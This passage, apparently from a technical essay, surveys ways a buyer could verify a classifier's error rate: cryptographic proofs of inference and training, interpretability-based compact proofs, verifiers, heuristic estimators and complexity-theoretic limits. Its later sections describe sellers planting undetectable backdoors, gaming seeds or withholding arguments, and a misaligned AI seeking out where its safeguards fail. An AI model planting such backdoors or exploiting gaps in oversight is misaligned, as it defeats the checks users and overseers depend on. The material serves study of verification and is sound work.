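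This makes the proof equivalent to a fresh test if the auditor draws the inputs at random from the right distribution. The buyer then has to add the sampling error.

Suppose the seller commits to the filter, and the buyer then draws 1,200 messages, has reviewers label them, and sends them to the seller. The seller proves that the committed filter gets 36 of them wrong, or 3%. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on its error rate is just under 4%. The buyer can use the same cut-off of 46 errors as in the plain test because the chance of a forged proof is negligible.

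The proof ties the answers to the committed weights, so the seller can't answer with a better model. The buyer still needs just as many test messages and labels as without the proof, and also has to let the seller see the messages, which some companies would refuse to do.

After the sale, the seller could still use a different model. South and colleagues suggest that users occasionally challenge the seller to prove that an answer came from the committed weights. If the seller's answers differ from the committed filter's on 5% of messages, 59 random challenges will expose this with 95% probability. For a filter with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, those proofs would take about an hour at most. Song proposes proofs that sample parts of the computation the provider actually ran, without using a rounded copy. At the default setting, though, a provider can skip almost half of the computation without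 failing the check. Lowering the share that can be skipped to 10% makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

Other buyers can check the published proof, but they have to trust whoever chose the messages, as they would with a published test record. Liang and colleagues assume an auditor who follows the rules. If a public lottery selects generated messages instead, every buyer can rely on the same proof, but it covers only generated messages, and somebody still has to supply correct labels. Buyers also have to correct for the number of commitments the seller published.

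### What proofs of training add

A proof of training shows that the committed weights came from running a stated program on a committed dataset. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Policharla, 2024) summarises work that produced such a proof for logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, on a 4-gigabyte dataset. Proving took about 4,000 times as much work as training.

For neural networks, the work of proving training grows with the number of training steps. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues could prove the adaptation of a small image network for as little as $282. Its accuracy was within one percentage point of ordinary training. For language models, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces the work by allowing only small adaptations of a base model. Its smaller configuration takes about 17 seconds per step, so 10,000 steps take almost two days. The final proof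 is 4.1 MB, and a laptop checks it in 0.18 seconds.

Proofs of training can help with old test sets, which the seller could have seen before committing. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues prove that no image in a training set closely resembles a given copyrighted image, at a cost of $108 for a set of 1,020 images. A seller could use the same method to prove that the training data contained none of the test messages. But if training started from a public base model, the proof doesn't cover the data used to train that model. It also doesn't show whether the seller repeatedly changed the training settings after looking at the test scores.

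A dishonest seller can also choose the random seed. In an experiment in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues pushed up to 13.4% of a model's confident predictions towards the opposite label by choosing among 1,000 seeds, although every training run was correct.

For some simple models, Tan and colleagues avoid the seed by proving something about the finished weights. Their training loss L includes a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² on large weights w. If the rest of the loss is convex, there is one best setting w*, where the slope of the loss is zero. The penalty makes the slope rise by at least λ for each unit of distance from w*, so

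‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖ / λ

where ∇L(w) is the slope at the seller's weights. With λ = 0.25 and a slope of 0.001, the weights are within 0.004 of the best setting. The seller proves only this one slope, however many steps training took, and the constraints can take up to 246 times less space than those for a whole training run.

"Best" here means best on the committed training data, which the seller may have curated.

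## Can the error rate be proved from the weights?

The procedures described so far depend on a sample or a dataset, so the buyer has to draw it or trust whoever did. A proof from the weights requires neither, but it works only if someone has written down the full distribution of inputs and their correct answers. No one can do this for real messages, so researchers have tried the method on small artificial tasks.

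### A program and a theorem

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues give a template for such proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. It consists of a program C, which reads a network's weights and outputs a number, and a theorem that for every possible setting w of the weights,

C(w) ≤ accuracy of the network with weights w

Someone has to prove the theorem only once for each architecture and task. A buyer can then run C on any network of that kind. If C outputs 0.97, the network errs on at most 3% of inputs. This bound holds however the seller trained the network, and it has no confidence level because the buyer draws no sample. The buyer needs the weights to run C, but a seller who wants to keep them secret could in principle run C and prove its output with a zk-SNARK.

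A program that always outputs zero satisfies the theorem but gives the buyer no useful information. A brute-force program outputs the network's exact accuracy by running it on every possible input, but this takes far too long for most tasks. Gross and colleagues looked for programs between these extremes and measured each proof's length by the number of operations its program performs.

### The largest of four numbers

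The experiment used 151 small transformers, each trained from a different random seed to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one attention layer and 8,320 weights. All 16.8 million possible sequences are equally likely, and the transformers get 99.92% of them right on average.

The network gives each of the 64 possible answers a score and outputs the one with the highest score. The attention layer assigns a weight to each of the four input numbers. Each number then adds to the scores in proportion to its weight, and the last number also adds to them directly. In the trained networks, a number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one and mainly raises its own score, so the network usually outputs the largest number. The direct contribution and the order of the numbers have little effect.

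One of the proofs uses this structure to avoid checking every sequence. For example, suppose the sequence is 17, 42, 5, 30 and the wrong answer is 30. The lead of 42 over 30 is a weighted average of four contributions, one from each number, if the direct contribution is spread over all four. Multiplying by the total weight turns this average into a sum without changing its sign. If order is ignored, the sum for 17, 42, 5, 30 is exactly halfway between the sums for 17, 42, 17, 30 and 5, 42, 5, 30. So if 42 beats 30 in both of those sequences, it also beats 30 in the original.

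The program therefore checks only sequences of the largest number, the last number and at most one other value, and assumes the least favourable order. There are at most 64³, or 262,144, combinations of three values. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof, because the work grows with the cube of the number of possible values. It certifies an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. This bound is below the true accuracy because the program counts a sequence as wrong whenever the network fails on one of the simpler sequences, even if it gets the original right.

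Another 100 strategies find the worst case for each part of the network separately, instead of going through all combinations of three values. For example, the program can find which number's direct contribution does the most harm when it comes last, and assume that every sequence ends in that number. This is fast, but it can combine worst cases that never occur together.

Suppose that when the largest number is even, one part adds 10 points to the right answer's lead and another subtracts about 10, and that when it is odd, neither part changes the lead. The total is always about zero, but adding each part's worst case gives about −10. The program can avoid most of this loss by moving the second part's average for each largest number into the first part before looking for the worst cases. In the experiment, this raised the bound from 34.9% to 70.2%.

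| Proof | Average accuracy bound | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2^47 (141 trillion) |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2^25 (34 million) |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2^21 (2 million) |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 34.9% | 2^21 |
| Sub-cubic, with a cruder approximation of the direct contribution | 0.0003% | 2^21 |

*Averages over 151 networks; operation counts rounded to the nearest power of two.*

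The cubic proof certifies an error rate of at most 4.7%, although the true rate is 0.08%. That is just low enough for a buyer who wants to reject error rates of 5% or more. But testing the network would work almost as well here, because anyone can generate random sequences and work out the right answers. By the zero-failure rule, 63 correct answers with no errors support the same 4.7% bound at 95% confidence, and a typical network passes that test about 95% of the time. Unlike the test, the proof can't be wrong because of an unlucky sample, and every buyer can rely on it without trusting a sample someone else drew.

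### Why small errors make the bounds useless

The table that determines the attention weights is the product of several matrices. In the trained networks, one simple pattern, "larger numbers get more weight", accounts for nearly all of the table and is about 600 times as strong as the next. Replacing the finished table with this pattern introduces little error. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying would save time, but the program would then have to allow for the discarded parts combining in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues found that this makes the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound becomes trivial.

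Suppose a score contains 10,000 leftover terms, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the sum is typically about 1 in magnitude, but in the worst case it is 100. If the right answer leads by 10 points, random leftovers almost never change the result, but a proof that uses only their sizes has to allow for 100, so it fails. A longer proof could calculate the actual sum for every input, but that would be close to brute force.

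Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, the problem will get worse in deeper networks.

### Modular addition and group operations

The networks in that experiment have no layers of ordinary neurons, which do much of the computation in most transformers. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies one-layer transformers with 512 such neurons. These networks add two numbers modulo 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11, and are right on all 3,481 possible pairs.

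Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate an integral. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle under a curve, and the total area is close to ⅔ · cos(k(a + b − c)), where a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer and k is one of a few frequencies. This value is largest when c is the correct sum. The curve's slope is at most 2, so each rectangle's width and position bound the difference between its area and the area under the curve. The program adds up these bounds without running the network on any input.

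For the four frequencies in their main network, the program's upper bounds on the relative error of this approximation range from 48% to 70%. The actual error is between 3% and 5%. The bounds are loose because Yip and colleagues don't know an efficient way to account for errors in neighbouring rectangles that partly cancel. The bounds also apply only to this layer's numerical output, so they don't show how often the network gives the right answer.

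Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, did obtain bounds on accuracy. They trained 100 networks with one hidden layer to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements and so 14,400 pairs. Their checking program reads the weights and a string that describes what each neuron does, which makes the string a certificate in the sense used for the filter. The program works in four steps:

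1. It uses the string to build an idealised network that follows the described algorithm exactly.
2. It runs the idealised network once to find the right answer's lead. The algorithm is symmetric, so the lead is the same for every pair.
3. For each pair, it calculates a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the pairs for which the lead is larger than this limit. The real network must be right on all of them.

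A false description can't produce a bound above the true accuracy. It only makes the idealised network less like the real one, which usually lowers the bound. The check takes 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force.

All 100 networks have essentially perfect accuracy, but the proven lower bound on accuracy averaged only 50.4%. It was at least 95% for 45 networks and 0% for roughly half, many of which use a somewhat different algorithm from the one in the description. Bounds based on an earlier explanation of the same kind of network were always 0%.

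Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, consider compact proofs a promising way to judge explanations of how networks work. A bound of 0% is useful for that purpose because it can reveal a gap in the explanation. For a seller, however, it means the proof system is incomplete, because an honest seller with a perfect network has about an even chance of being unable to prove anything.

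### Larger networks

In all these cases, researchers had to work out by hand how the network operates and then write a proof to match. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate this. A crosscoder is a second network that learns to describe the activity in many layers of a model with a single list of features. The proof follows the difference between the model's real activity and the crosscoder's reconstruction through the layers. If ε is the largest possible difference after one layer, the largest possible difference after the next is

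K · ε + (new error in that layer)

where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference. These factors multiply. If each layer could double a difference, an error of 0.001 could grow to about 1 after ten layers, even if the layers rarely magnify anything in practice.

The main experiments use a 33-million-parameter language model that writes stories. The bounds are vacuous for the whole model and non-vacuous only for individual neuron layers. Much of the new error comes from features that affect the same neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid this raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80%, but made the reconstruction about 20% less accurate. The proposed proofs also concern the model's loss on its training data, so even a better bound wouldn't give an error rate on new text.

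The transformer that finds the largest number, which has about 8,300 weights, therefore seems to be the biggest one for which anyone has proved a non-trivial bound on overall accuracy without sampling or brute force. The story-writing model has about 4,000 times as many.

### Neural network verifiers

Software called a neural network verifier can also prove statements about a network from its weights. It checks whether any input in a given region violates a given property, rather than how often the network errs. For the filter, it could check whether any change of at most 1% in a certain message's features turns "block" into "allow".

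If the software finds such an input, anyone can check it by running the network. Proving that none exists is harder. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for networks whose neurons replace negative numbers with zero. The software divides the problem into cases according to whether a neuron's input is positive or negative. Once these signs are fixed, the network is a set of linear equations. To rule out a case, the software adds multiples of these equations to get one that contradicts the limits on the variables. In one example, the sum has to equal zero, but the limits keep it at −2 or below.

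The proof is a tree of cases with a list of multipliers at the end of each branch. A separate, simpler program can check it, which protects users from bugs and rounding errors in the verifier. A network with n neurons can produce up to 2^n cases, so the proofs can be very large. Isac and colleagues reduced the average proof size by 37% to 82% by removing unnecessary steps.

These proofs don't give an error rate. If the buyer asks whether the filter ever makes a mistake, the proof is a single mistake, whether the filter errs on 3% of messages or 30%. A buyer who knew the full distribution could divide the inputs into regions and use the software to prove that some contain no errors. If those regions made up 97% of the traffic, the error rate would be at most 3%. But covering that much traffic might take an enormous number of regions, and counting errors exactly can be even harder than finding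 one.

### Estimates instead of proofs

Suppose a fraudulent message gets through the filter only if two checks both miss it. The first check misses 10% of fraudulent messages and the second misses 20%. A proof that uses only these two figures must allow for the second check missing everything the first one misses, so it can't give a bound below 10%. Someone who assumed the checks were independent would estimate 2%.

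In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu asked whether this kind of reasoning could be made as precise as proof. They defined a heuristic estimator as a program that estimates a mathematical quantity. In the version discussed in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), the program also receives a set of arguments, and its estimate should be reasonable in light of them. For example, if one argument is that both checks rely on suspicious links and so miss many of the same messages, the estimate should rise above 2%. Christiano, Neyman and Xu left open whether any program meets all their requirements.

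The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, develops this approach for neural networks. In the example with 10,000 leftover terms, presuming that the signs are independent gives an estimate of about 1, instead of a worst case of 100. Gross and colleagues suggest the approach as a possible solution to their problem with leftover errors.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

This programme relies on the idea that if a network does something very surprising, there is a reason someone could point out. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed a similar principle for mathematics in 2023. Neyman (2024) restates that principle for circuits in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, as the claim that if a circuit behaves surprisingly, a short deductive argument explains why.

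Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, describe a precise version. It concerns random reversible circuits that map 3n-bit strings to 3n-bit strings. The surprising property is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If their outputs were independent and random, about 1,000 of them would also end in ten zeros, so having none would be an extraordinary coincidence.

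According to the conjecture, there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and an explanation as input. Every circuit with the surprising property has an explanation that makes the program accept, while 99% of random circuits have none. The program may accept some circuits without the property.

Dunbar and Aaronson suggest testing the same idea on random neural networks, where the surprising property would be that no input in a given set produces an output whose numbers are all negative. They use a standard approximation for wide networks to show that the outputs for different inputs are nearly independent if the function that each neuron applies is nonlinear and averages to zero over a bell curve. The conjecture's truth would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable traces in a network, but if the conjecture is false, networks that nobody can explain may be common. UK AISI's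 research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* lists proving the conjecture as an open problem.

### Estimating a network's output without running it

The Alignment Research Center published its latest results on such estimates in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026). Their method estimates a network's average output over inputs drawn from a bell curve, without running the network on any inputs. It calculates how each layer changes the averages and correlations of the neurons' values, along with higher-order statistics that measure how far these values depart from a bell curve.

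They prove that for random networks of a fixed depth, the method can reach a small target error with less computation than sampling, by a factor that grows in proportion to the network's width. The theorem covers networks with polynomial activation functions, but the experiments also used more common ones. For networks with four hidden layers and 256 neurons per layer (about 330,000 weights), the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 10 to 100. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

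The method is especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. With the computation needed to run a network on 5,695 samples, it could estimate probabilities of about one in 570,000 with a typical error of less than 30%. That many samples would usually contain no such event.

However, the theorem and most of the experiments are about networks with random weights. They also require an input distribution with an explicit formula. The method helped train a very small network, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because its guarantees don't cover partly trained networks.

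### Should a buyer accept less than proof?

Proofs may never work for large networks, but a buyer who relies on a 95% confidence level already accepts some risk of error. UK AISI expects many arguments about AI systems, such as those about rare failures, to be informal or probabilistic, and wants computers to be able to check them. Checkable estimates could be especially useful for failures that are too rare to show up in a test.

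But the risk in a test comes from the buyer's own random draw, which the seller can't influence, so the buyer can calculate that risk. A heuristic estimate involves no random draw. It goes wrong when nobody points out an important correlation, and a dishonest seller can choose which arguments to supply. If the seller knows that the second check misses everything the first one misses, the seller can keep quiet about it, and the estimate stays at 2% even though 10% of fraudulent messages get through.

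It isn't clear what soundness would mean for such estimates. The conjecture allows the checking program to err on 1% of random circuits, and a dishonest seller could look for one of those. Similarly, the guarantee for random networks covers the average error over all possible weights, but the seller chooses the weights. Dunbar and Aaronson also point out that cryptography can, in the worst case, hide what a model does even from someone who has its weights.

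Wu, Lecomte and colleagues expect that estimating the behaviour of a trained or deliberately chosen network will require information about how it was trained or chosen. With that information, they conjecture, methods that work from the weights could match any other way of estimating the network's behaviour. An honest seller could provide the training history, and a cryptographic proof of training could confirm it. But that proof wouldn't show whether the seller had trained 1,000 networks and picked the one whose estimate was furthest below its true error rate.

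## Can error rates too small to sample be proved?

A test with three million messages can support a claim of one error in a million, but a claim of one error in 2^100 would need more messages than anyone could ever process. A proof might still establish such a rate. To find out what is possible in principle, suppose someone has written down both the input distribution and the correct labels, as the proofs in the previous section require.

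One public program turns n random bits into a message, and another gives each message's correct label. Computer scientists model such programs as circuits, which are fixed networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. Together with the filter, the two programs form a single circuit B, which takes n bits and outputs 1 exactly if the filter gets the resulting message wrong. Call a string of n bits bad if B outputs 1 on it. The error rate is then a matter of counting:

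error rate = (number of bad strings) / 2^n

With n = 100, a single bad string means an error rate of about 8 × 10^(−31). The label program would have to be too slow for everyday use, because otherwise the buyer could run it and wouldn't need the filter.

### A fixed tolerance gap

If the buyer only wants to tell a 3% error rate from a 5% one, the number of random bits doesn't matter. The buyer can run B on 1,200 random strings and count the ones, as in the plain test, without a certificate.

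A certificate becomes interesting if the buyer wants certainty and so can't rely on random choices. There are at most 2^1,000,000 circuits whose descriptions take a million bits. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, a random list of about 3.5 billion test strings will almost certainly give the error rate of every such circuit to within one percentage point, so good lists exist. But if the seller supplies the list, the buyer can't easily tell whether it is good or whether the seller left out strings that the circuit misclassifies.

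Nobody knows whether short certificates that a buyer can check without random choices exist for all circuits. If they did, every problem that randomised programs can solve quickly would have short, conventional proofs, which theorists write as BPP ⊆ NP. Suppose a fast randomised program answers yes-or-no questions and is almost always right. If the true answer to a question is "yes", very few random strings make the program answer "no", and if it is "no", almost all of them do. A certificate that few strings produce a "no" would therefore prove the answer "yes" without randomness. Such certificates would also imply that some problems solvable in exponential time with the help of a proof have no small circuits, which researchers have been trying to prove for decades.

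Most theorists expect that fast programs don't need randomness. If they are right, the certificates exist but are useless, because the buyer could estimate the error rate without random choices or help from the seller.

### Looking for a single bad string

For exponentially small gaps, the buyer's problem includes one of the best-known hard problems in computer science, which is to decide whether any setting of n yes/no variables makes a given logical formula true. Any such setting proves that the formula is satisfiable, but when none exists, nobody knows a way to prove this that is always short.

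Any formula can be turned into a filter. Let each message consist of n random bits, let "allow" always be the correct label, and let the filter block a message exactly when its bits make the formula true. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the filter never errs. Otherwise, it errs on at least one message, so its error rate is at least 2^(−n). A proof that the error rate is below 2^(−n) is therefore a proof that the formula is unsatisfiable.

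NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that can be checked quickly without random choices. coNP is the class for which every "no" has such a proof. Unsatisfiability is as hard to prove as anything in coNP, so if every unsatisfiable circuit had a short single-message proof of this kind, NP and coNP would be equal, which almost no theorist expects.

Letting the buyer make random choices and exchange a few messages with the seller would hardly help. Boppana, Håstad and Zachos showed in 1987 that if unsatisfiability had short interactive proofs with a constant number of rounds, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. The hierarchy consists of questions that alternate between "there is" and "for every", such as "is there a filter that, for every message, gives the right label?" Each added alternation seems to make the questions harder. If the hierarchy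 collapsed, one "there is" and one "for every" would be enough to express every question in it.

The problem is hard because the gap between the two possible error rates is tiny, even when the rates themselves are large. Suppose each message has one more random bit, and the filter always errs when that bit is 0. When the bit is 1, the filter errs exactly when the message's other bits make the formula true. The error rate is then exactly 50% if the formula is unsatisfiable and very slightly higher if it is satisfiable. Telling these two rates apart is just as hard as before.

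These results apply to proof systems that work for every circuit. A particular filter may still have a short proof, and the compact proofs in the previous section rely on structure in trained networks that worst-case circuits lack.

### Counting errors over many rounds

With enough rounds, the buyer can check the exact number of bad strings. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan showed this in a paper published in 1992. They used the sum-check protocol, which later became the basis of proofs about neural networks' arithmetic.

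Suppose messages come from three random bits and the filter errs only on the string 110. The circuit B then agrees with the polynomial

B(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁ · x₂ · (1 − x₃)

which is 1 on that string and 0 on the other seven. The sum over all eight strings is 1, but the seller claims that it is 0. Both parties calculate modulo 101.

As before, the seller sends a polynomial in one variable, X, in each round, and the buyer checks it and picks a random number for X. The conversation might go like this:

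| Round | Claimed sum | True sum | Seller's polynomial | True polynomial | Buyer's random number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 − 2X | X | 10 |
| 2 | 82 | 10 | 82X | 10X | 4 |
| 3 | 25 | 40 | 25 − 25X | 40 − 40X | 7 |

In the first round, the seller's polynomial passes the check because its values at 0 and 1 are 1 and −1, which add up to the claimed 0. At X = 10 it equals −19, which is 82 modulo 101, so the seller must then defend a claimed sum of 82 when the true sum is 10. After the third round, the seller's polynomial gives 52. The buyer computes B(10, 4, 7) directly and gets 63, which exposes the lie. The point (10, 4, 7) doesn't correspond to any message, but B still has a value there.

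The buyer would have missed the lie if the first random number had been 34, because both polynomials equal 34 there. The earlier bound of nd/p, with n = 3 variables, degree d = 1 and p = 101, limits the seller's chance of deceiving the buyer to 3/101, or about 3%.

Larger problems need a prime larger than the number of strings. With a prime of 101, a filter with exactly 101 bad strings would appear to have none. For a formula with 100 variables whose polynomial has degree at most 1,000 in each, a prime of about 2^101 limits the seller's chance of success to about 4 × 10^(−26). The seller's polynomials take up about 1.3 megabytes in total.

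For a general circuit, the two parties can add a variable for every gate, along with conditions requiring each gate's value to follow from its inputs. Each input string has exactly one consistent set of gate values, so the count stays the same. But each gate adds a round, so a filter with a billion gates needs more than a billion rounds.

### Why the seller's work is exponential

The buyer's work in this protocol grows only polynomially, but the honest seller has to add up an exponential number of terms. With 100 variables, a single value of the first polynomial is a sum of 2^99 terms. Adding them at a billion terms per second would take about 20 trillion years.

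With 40 variables and a degree of 1,000, the proof takes about 13 days at a billion terms per second if the seller adds up every sum term by term. But a buyer with the same computer could try all 2^40 strings in 18 minutes. The proof would make sense only for a buyer whose computer is hundreds of times slower than the seller's, or for many such buyers who each want to check the claim.

We can't expect to remove the seller's exponential work in general. If an honest seller could work quickly on every circuit, anyone could play both parts and quickly find out whether a formula is satisfiable. If the seller needed extra information to work quickly, such as notes from designing the filter, the seller could send it to the buyer, who could then play both parts. That would be a short single-message proof, and if it worked for every circuit, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

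### Longer messages and fewer rounds

The collapse results rule out short proofs, but longer ones can still be faster to check than trying every string. Williams (2016), in *Strong ETH Breaks With Merlin and Arthur*, gave a single-message proof of the number of bad strings. The proof's length is roughly 2^(n/2), and the buyer checks it in about the same time using a few random choices.

For 40 random bits, the method splits each string into a 20-bit beginning and a 20-bit ending. There are 2^20, or about a million, possible beginnings.

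1. Both parties number the beginnings and construct 20 polynomials in one variable z. At z = i, the j-th polynomial gives the j-th bit of beginning number i.
2. They substitute these polynomials for the first 20 bits in B and add up the result over all endings. This defines a polynomial R(z), whose value at z = i is the number of bad strings with beginning number i.
3. The seller sends a polynomial Q and claims that it equals R.
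4. The buyer picks a random number r and checks that Q(r) = R(r). Working out R(r) takes about a million evaluations of B, one for each ending.
5. If the check succeeds, the buyer evaluates Q at every beginning and adds up the values.

If B has degree 1,000, Q has about a billion coefficients, and the message takes up about 8 gigabytes. A false Q agrees with R on at most about a billion points, so if the buyer picks r at random from 2^64 numbers, the chance of failing to detect it is less than one in ten billion. For 100 random bits, the same method would need a message whose number of coefficients is at least 2^50 times the degree of B.

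The method also requires B to be shallow, meaning that the number of gates on any path through it grows more slowly than n. Otherwise the degree of the polynomial can become enormous. A large neural network fails this requirement unless n is huge, because it has dozens of layers that each add up thousands of products.

Extra rounds shorten the messages. Williams shows that with n random bits and c rounds, their length falls to about 2^(n/(c+1)), apart from polynomial factors. For 60 random bits, this expression is about a billion with a single message, 32,768 with three rounds and 1,024 with five. These results are consistent with an earlier conjecture by Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson that proofs of exact counts remain exponentially long for any constant number of rounds.

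Without a random choice, the buyer could check that Q equals R by comparing them at more points than their degree, but this again takes about 2^n steps. Under a widely studied hypothesis, no proof checked without randomness can establish unsatisfiability much faster than trying every setting. Williams refuted the corresponding hypothesis for proofs checked with randomness. He also showed that even a modest improvement in comparing such polynomials without randomness would imply new limits on what small circuits can do.

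### Two sellers who check each other

The bisection in refereed learning uses no polynomials. Canetti and colleagues assume that the buyer can question two provers, at least one of whom is honest. For the filter, the provers might be two competing sellers.

Suppose again that the filter errs only on 110, and its seller claims that there are no bad strings. The buyer asks how many bad strings start with 0 and how many start with 1. The seller has to answer zero for both, since the two numbers must add up to zero. The rival points to the half that starts with 1. The seller splits that half the same way, and the rival points to the strings that start with 11, and then to 110. The buyer runs the filter on that one message and finds the mistake.

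With 100 random bits, this takes 100 splits. The buyer is certain to find the lie because the rival knows where it is. In the spot check that used a similar series of totals, the buyer chose each half at random and would usually have missed a single false verdict. The seller and the rival also swap roles, to protect an honest seller from a lying rival.

Canetti and colleagues use this to choose the better of two models, even when both have error rates far too small to measure. Only the inputs on which the models disagree matter. Suppose the models are message filters, each message has a correct label of "block" or "allow", and one filter's error rate is at least twice the other's. When the filters disagree, exactly one is wrong, and the better filter is the wrong one at most a third of the time. The buyer can draw 23 random disagreements and pick the filter that is right on most of them.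 This gives the right choice with at least 95% probability, whether the error rates are one in ten and one in twenty or one in a trillion and one in two trillion.

If only one string in a trillion leads to a disagreement, ordinary sampling would almost never find one. Instead, the buyer has the provers establish by bisection how many such strings there are. The buyer then picks a random position in the ordered list of these strings, say the 5,000th, and asks for the string there. Another bisection confirms that exactly 4,999 such strings come before it.

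The buyer also needs the correct labels of those 23 messages, and gets them from the provers. At least one prover is honest, so any label they agree on is correct. The first time they disagree, the buyer looks up the correct label and from then on relies on the prover who was right, so the buyer never has to look up more than one label. Canetti and colleagues have in mind cases such as predicting how proteins interact, where checking one prediction can mean making the proteins and imaging them with an electron microscope.

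The buyer must be able to ask about messages it chooses. If it only receives random labelled messages, it needs on the order of 1/η of them to distinguish two filters that differ on a share η of messages, however many provers there are. The buyer must also be able to find out how likely any given message is, which is possible for generated messages but not for real traffic. The buyer won't notice if the two sellers agree on the same lie.

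The provers' work is again exponential, and Canetti and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable for models the provers can only query. Suppose two filters each block a different secret string out of 2^n, and the correct labels match one of the filters. A prover cannot tell the filters apart until it finds one of the two strings, which takes on the order of 2^n queries.

Reading the filters' code doesn't help in general. For any formula, we can build two filters. One blocks a message if it makes the formula true and its first bit is 1, and the other blocks a message if it makes the formula true and its first bit is 0. We then choose one filter at random and define its verdicts to be the correct labels. If the formula is satisfiable, the chosen filter never errs and the other does, so the protocol has to pick the chosen one most of the time. If the formula is unsatisfiable, neither filter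 blocks anything, and the protocol can only guess. Anyone who could run all the parties quickly could therefore find out whether the formula is satisfiable by repeating this process.

This applies to protocols that guarantee an error rate within some factor of the better filter's, however small both rates are. If the buyer allows a fixed additive difference, sampling works again and the provers can be fast. They can also be fast if the filters have a simple structure. For example, if each of two filters depends on ten known features out of 100, the provers need to check only about a million combinations.

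### Is one error in a million too small to check?

Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that such results make the safety of powerful AI systems unattainable. According to the paper's plain-language summary, checking whether an AI's error rate is below "any practical safety threshold", such as one error in a million, is coNP-complete and could take longer than the age of the universe.

The proofs do not support this for a threshold of one in a million. They use the reduction from unsatisfiability (in the equivalent form of checking that a formula is always true), so they require a threshold below 2^(−m), where m is the number of input bits. At one in a million, the system can have at most 19 input bits, or 524,288 possible inputs, and a laptop can try them all. Yao also mentions a tolerance of one in a billion for high-stakes uses such as aviation. The reduction then covers at most 29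 bits, or 537 million inputs, which a computer can check in nine minutes at a million per second.

For systems with more input bits, the buyer can sample. Suppose the buyer wants to accept an error rate of one in two million and reject a rate of one in a million. Testing about 31 million random inputs, and accepting if at most 22 produce errors, gives 95% confidence either way. At a million inputs per second, this takes half a minute. For one in a billion, with the same factor of two between the rates, it takes almost nine hours. Sampling becomes impractical at much smaller rates, and is already impractical at one in a million if people have to supply the correct answers, but this is because of the effort needed to get the answers rather than coNP-completeness.

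The claim is right if there is no tolerance gap. Someone could build a filter that makes exactly as many errors as the threshold allows, and makes more only if some formula is satisfiable. Its error rate is then at most one in a million exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, however many input bits there are. So checking is hard in the worst case if the filter may be an arbitrary circuit and the threshold is exact or the gap shrinks exponentially with the number of input bits. This does not show that a particular trained network is hard to check.

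*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) makes a similar argument without a tolerance gap. In one example, a system outputs 1 for every number between 0 and 1 that is larger than θ, and counts as aligned if θ is at most a limit of 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values, so a verifier who never queries that range can't tell them apart. But a verifier who knows the limit can separate them by querying 0.05, and one who queries at random has a 95% chance of hitting the range within 149 attempts. Agarwal's general bound for this example rules out both strategies by assuming a deterministic verifier and letting an opponent place the limit after the queries are fixed. The bound does not apply to a verifier who makes random choices and accepts a tolerance gap.

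### When someone chooses the inputs

If messages arrive at random, an error rate of one in a trillion hardly matters to a buyer. But a fraudster chooses which messages to send, needs only one that the classifier gets wrong, and can send it as often as they like. Yao gives this as a reason for worst-case guarantees, arguing that a capable AI system with the wrong goals would also seek out the rare cases in which its safeguards fail.

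The seller may even have planted the bad messages. Suppose the filter allows any message that ends in a 256-bit code known only to the seller. A random message has about a one in 10^77 chance of ending in that code, so testing random messages won't find one. The seller can get any fraudulent message through by adding the code, although anyone who intercepts one such message can reuse the code. A digital signature avoids this weakness, because each message needs a different code and only the holder of a secret key can produce it.

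Goldwasser and three co-authors showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, sellers can hide such backdoors so well that someone who can only query the model can't feasibly find even one input on which it differs from an honestly trained model. For certain simple kinds of network, they also hid backdoors from people who have the weights. Someone with the backdoor's key can change almost any input slightly and get the output they want.

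A certified error rate, whether 3% or one in a trillion, doesn't rule out a backdoor. A proof that the filter makes no errors on any possible input would rule one out, but in this case general proofs need either very long messages or a seller with enormous computing power.

### Proving each answer

Another approach is to have the model prove every answer it gives. Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum described such self-proving models in 2024. The user runs a fixed checking program on each answer and uses only the answers that pass.

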